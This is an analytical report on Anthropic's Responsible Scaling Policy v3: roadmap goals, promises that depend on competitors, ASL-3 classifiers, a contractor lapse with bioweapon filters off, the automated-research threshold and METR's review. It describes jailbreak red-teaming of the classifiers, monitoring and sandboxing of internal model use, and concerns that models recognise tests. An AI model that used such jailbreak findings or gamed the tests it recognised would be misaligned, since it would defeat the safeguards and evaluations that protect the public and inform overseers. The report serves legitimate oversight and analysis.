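Anthropic's concrete plans are now mostly in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and publicly grades itself against them. They are not hard commitments, and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

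The Roadmap mainly helps with the question about implementation, because outsiders know when to look for results if a goal has a date. The best example so far is a goal to find jailbreaks in the chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties held between April and September.

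Other goals are less informative about safety. In April, Anthropic counted its moonshot security goal as achieved because it had launched the projects, and it then set more detailed goals for them. Launching research is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal. A newer goal concerns policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap of 19 October includes plans for a framework on the pace of AI development.

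The Roadmap can't show whether the mitigations are enough to keep the risk within the threshold, because Anthropic chooses goals it thinks it can reach, and reaching them may not be enough.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes firmer promises for three situations.

1. It has a model past the automated AI research threshold, or will soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
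2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of its own. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
3. A competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result but won't necessarily delay anything.

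The first two promises are real constraints, but they don't cover the situation that most worries Anthropic, a close race with at least one careless rival. They also don't apply below the automated research threshold, so a model's ability to help design a new pathogen would not trigger them by itself.

Because of the old footnote on competitors, Anthropic's safeguards were never fully unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong mitigations that it could lower, but now starts with weaker ones that it promises to raise if it has a clear lead or its competitors do better.

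### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

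In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic added that thresholds had failed to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

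A second justification is that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this argument and refer readers to a longer defence by Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0. The argument is persuasive up to a point, because a company that will suffer for an honest answer is a poor judge of its own models. But it supports having someone outside the company make the judgement at least as well as it supports removing the consequences.

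The collective action argument is also stronger against a promise to pause than against a promise to build safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" to show how hard high security is, but the standard in Anthropic's table is SL4, one level lower. SL4 may still be too expensive for one company, but RAND's view of SL5 doesn't show that. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic could have promised more by itself, such as minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals.

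Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, then warmed to it. They value the new transparency, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally, and prefer an honest statement of limits to promises that the company wouldn't keep. They also stress that Anthropic has not lowered any existing mitigation. They worry that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

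Mowshowitz is much harsher. His first post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He writes, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them. He also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy but agrees that the company and many of its staff had made the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. The Midas Project also objects to the loss of firm commitments.

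Mowshowitz promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The closest case so far came in November 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

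These steps suggest that Anthropic will accept some delay to get mitigations in place, even when its policy doesn't require it. They are still voluntary, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

### Which commitments the objections concern

The complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause falls mainly under Commitment IV, which covers holding back a model whose risks are too high. In version 3.4, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But dropping the commitment also weakens Anthropic's position under Commitment III. Anthropic says it wanted the old policy to make safeguards a requirement for launching and training models, and that this pressure produced better filters. The threat of a pause was therefore part of how it got mitigations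 built on time.

Two other changes clearly fall under Commitment III: Anthropic moved protection against state-level theft from its own requirements to its advice for the industry, and it dropped the affirmative case. The risk of imitation is a serious concern for the industry but isn't a breach by Anthropic. Broken trust mostly affects how much weight a reader should give to the words "we will".

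The Seoul clause on evolving approaches covers the rewrite itself, since Anthropic published the new text, its reasons and a log of later changes. Whether the new policy still satisfies Commitment III depends on how strictly one reads the commitment. Anthropic now explains more about the most dangerous systems than it did when its policy left ASL-4 undefined, but it promises less. The fuller explanation helps if a good explanation is enough, but the weaker promises count against the policy if the explanation must cover mitigations that the company will actually implement.

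### The Frontier Compliance Framework and a later grade

Anthropic also describes its mitigations in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a public document it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic says in the RSP that it addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents like this one, so a fair assessment should count both the RSP and the framework.

The Midas Project claims that the compliance framework includes no binding mitigations, but this is unconfirmed. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a specific safeguard promised in a framework would have legal force that the RSP lacks. A general description of Anthropic's approach would give the state much less to enforce.

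In its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks and a C+ overall. The framework grade is more relevant to Commitment III. It isn't comparable to the Seoul Tracker's B-, which was for a different policy.

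## Checking delivery: whether the described safeguards were put in place

A written account of safeguards is of little use if the company never builds them, unknowingly leaves them switched off, or gives outsiders no way to check.

Anthropic's record on the ASL-3 safeguards is good, apart from one long lapse that it later disclosed. There is much less evidence that it put the planned safeguards for automated AI research in place. Anthropic says it has met the automated AI research threshold, but only one of the safety projects it planned for that threshold is clearly finished.

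### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic activated both ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It called the step precautionary because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the CBRN threshold, as it had for earlier models, but had not established that it did. In one trial, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 63% with Claude Opus 4, compared with 25% for people with ordinary internet access. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2.

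The RSP already required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if the company couldn't show otherwise, so calling the decision "precautionary" makes it sound more voluntary than it was. But the rule worked, since Anthropic applied burdensome safeguards to its best model when it was only unsure whether the model was over the threshold.

For deployment, Anthropic switched on Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations in real time against written rules about what is allowed. It also used monitoring, bug bounties, threat intelligence and exemptions for vetted users. For security, it described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are very large files, these limits slow a theft and give staff time to notice it.

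These measures closely match the nonbinding plans Anthropic published in October 2024. They match the policy a little less closely. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers at first targeted only biological weapons, which Anthropic thought accounted for most of the risk. Anthropic had also narrowed the rule on insiders eight days before the launch.

The clearest published test results came from earlier versions of the classifiers, running on an older model. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that 183 outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A more usable version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge that February, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with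 a universal jailbreak.

The filters made misuse much harder but not impossible, and because the policy set no pass mark, outsiders couldn't tell whether that was enough.

### The contractor lapse

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months without the chemical and biological classifiers. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosures, says Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

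ASL-3 began in late May 2025 and the disclosure came in mid-August 2026, so an unbroken eleven-month gap must have included February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. Readers of that report were relying on a safeguard that was missing for a whole class of users.

The low rating may well be right, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, and a conversation without a filter isn't necessarily dangerous. But the RSP allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users under access controls, and an exemption that the company doesn't know about can't qualify.

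### Meeting the automated research threshold

Anthropic disclosed in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, that it had met the automated research threshold. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage in which Anthropic bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

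The policy allows this because Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

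One good reason to act on expectations is that, as Zinner points out, the research behind benchmark scores is already over by the time the scores reveal faster progress. Anthropic's filings support this. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

The RSP attaches five mitigations to the threshold. The public record on each is uneven:

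1. **Security research.** Anthropic has launched its "moonshot" projects, but it is not established that it has completed any.
2. **Logging all critical AI development.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of Claude. The appendix covers automated checks of past activity, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach. This is part of the "eyes on everything" state that Anthropic promised, but that promise also covers human insiders and training data. How close Anthropic is to the full version is not established.
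3. **Alignment assessments.** Anthropic uses one in the August report to argue that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad goals that it has missed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
4. **Internal red-teaming.** Anthropic has completed this goal. It concerned filters for chemical and biological weapons, while the bug bounties used for comparison targeted the biological ones.
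5. **Risk Reports with external review.** Anthropic published the August report before it decided that it had met the threshold. METR reviewed the section on automated research. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic published a review that counts as evidence against the third item. It had a Claude model assess the August report's section on misalignment. The Next Web reports that the review found the section largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may do well on it because it has seen the material before. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, but its criticism went against the company's interest.

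The RSP sets no deadline for finishing these mitigations once Anthropic meets the threshold. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications" and plans further reports. Because Anthropic met the threshold based on expected progress, it may have some time before the models it is worried about arrive. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the filing doesn't identify those models or give an expected date for them.

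### METR's assessment

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent just over eleven weeks inside the company, ending on 29 October 2026, and together worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

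METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain too.

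Readers can do little to narrow the range themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its decision on five days later. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

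This is a fair reason under the Seoul commitments' exception for sensitive information. It also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. But METR did negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

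The sharper criticism was about the wording of the public report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more tentative private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

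METR is right about this. "Less than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and a reader deciding whether the mitigations were urgent needed to know which figure was closer. If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to this criticism. Its November decision moved in METR's direction, but Anthropic based it on expected progress, so it didn't concede that the July models had crossed the threshold.

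### What an outsider can verify

Most of what outsiders know about these safeguards comes from Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. For each model, it must describe the mitigations in place and how effective they are. It must also estimate the remaining risk, say whether its thresholds have been crossed, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead.

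Anthropic must also either keep to the mitigations it describes or report noteworthy departures from them, even temporary ones, and it must report any Roadmap goals it missed. These rules should reveal problems like the contractor lapse, which was made public, but only after Anthropic had noticed it.

The reports have been franker than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) admits to having wrongly doubted them and credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it didn't have to. Mowshowitz adds the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

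The reports are also getting harder to write well. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its August assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements.

External review is the best check on delivery, and METR has used it to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey Anthropic relied on, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

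Review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it or if a report on a model past the automated research threshold is heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly unredacted version.

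The November decision exposes a gap in this rule. Compulsory review depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular *model* has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its November decision on future models and overall progress. Read literally, the rule could allow the company to pass its own threshold without any model triggering a review. Anthropic's separate plan for the threshold promises reports "subject to external review", which suggests it would accept a review anyway, and the next Risk Report will be the first test of this.

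The annual outside review of procedures is no substitute for checking that the safeguards were put in place, because a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time and kept its log of policy changes without testing whether the filters were running.
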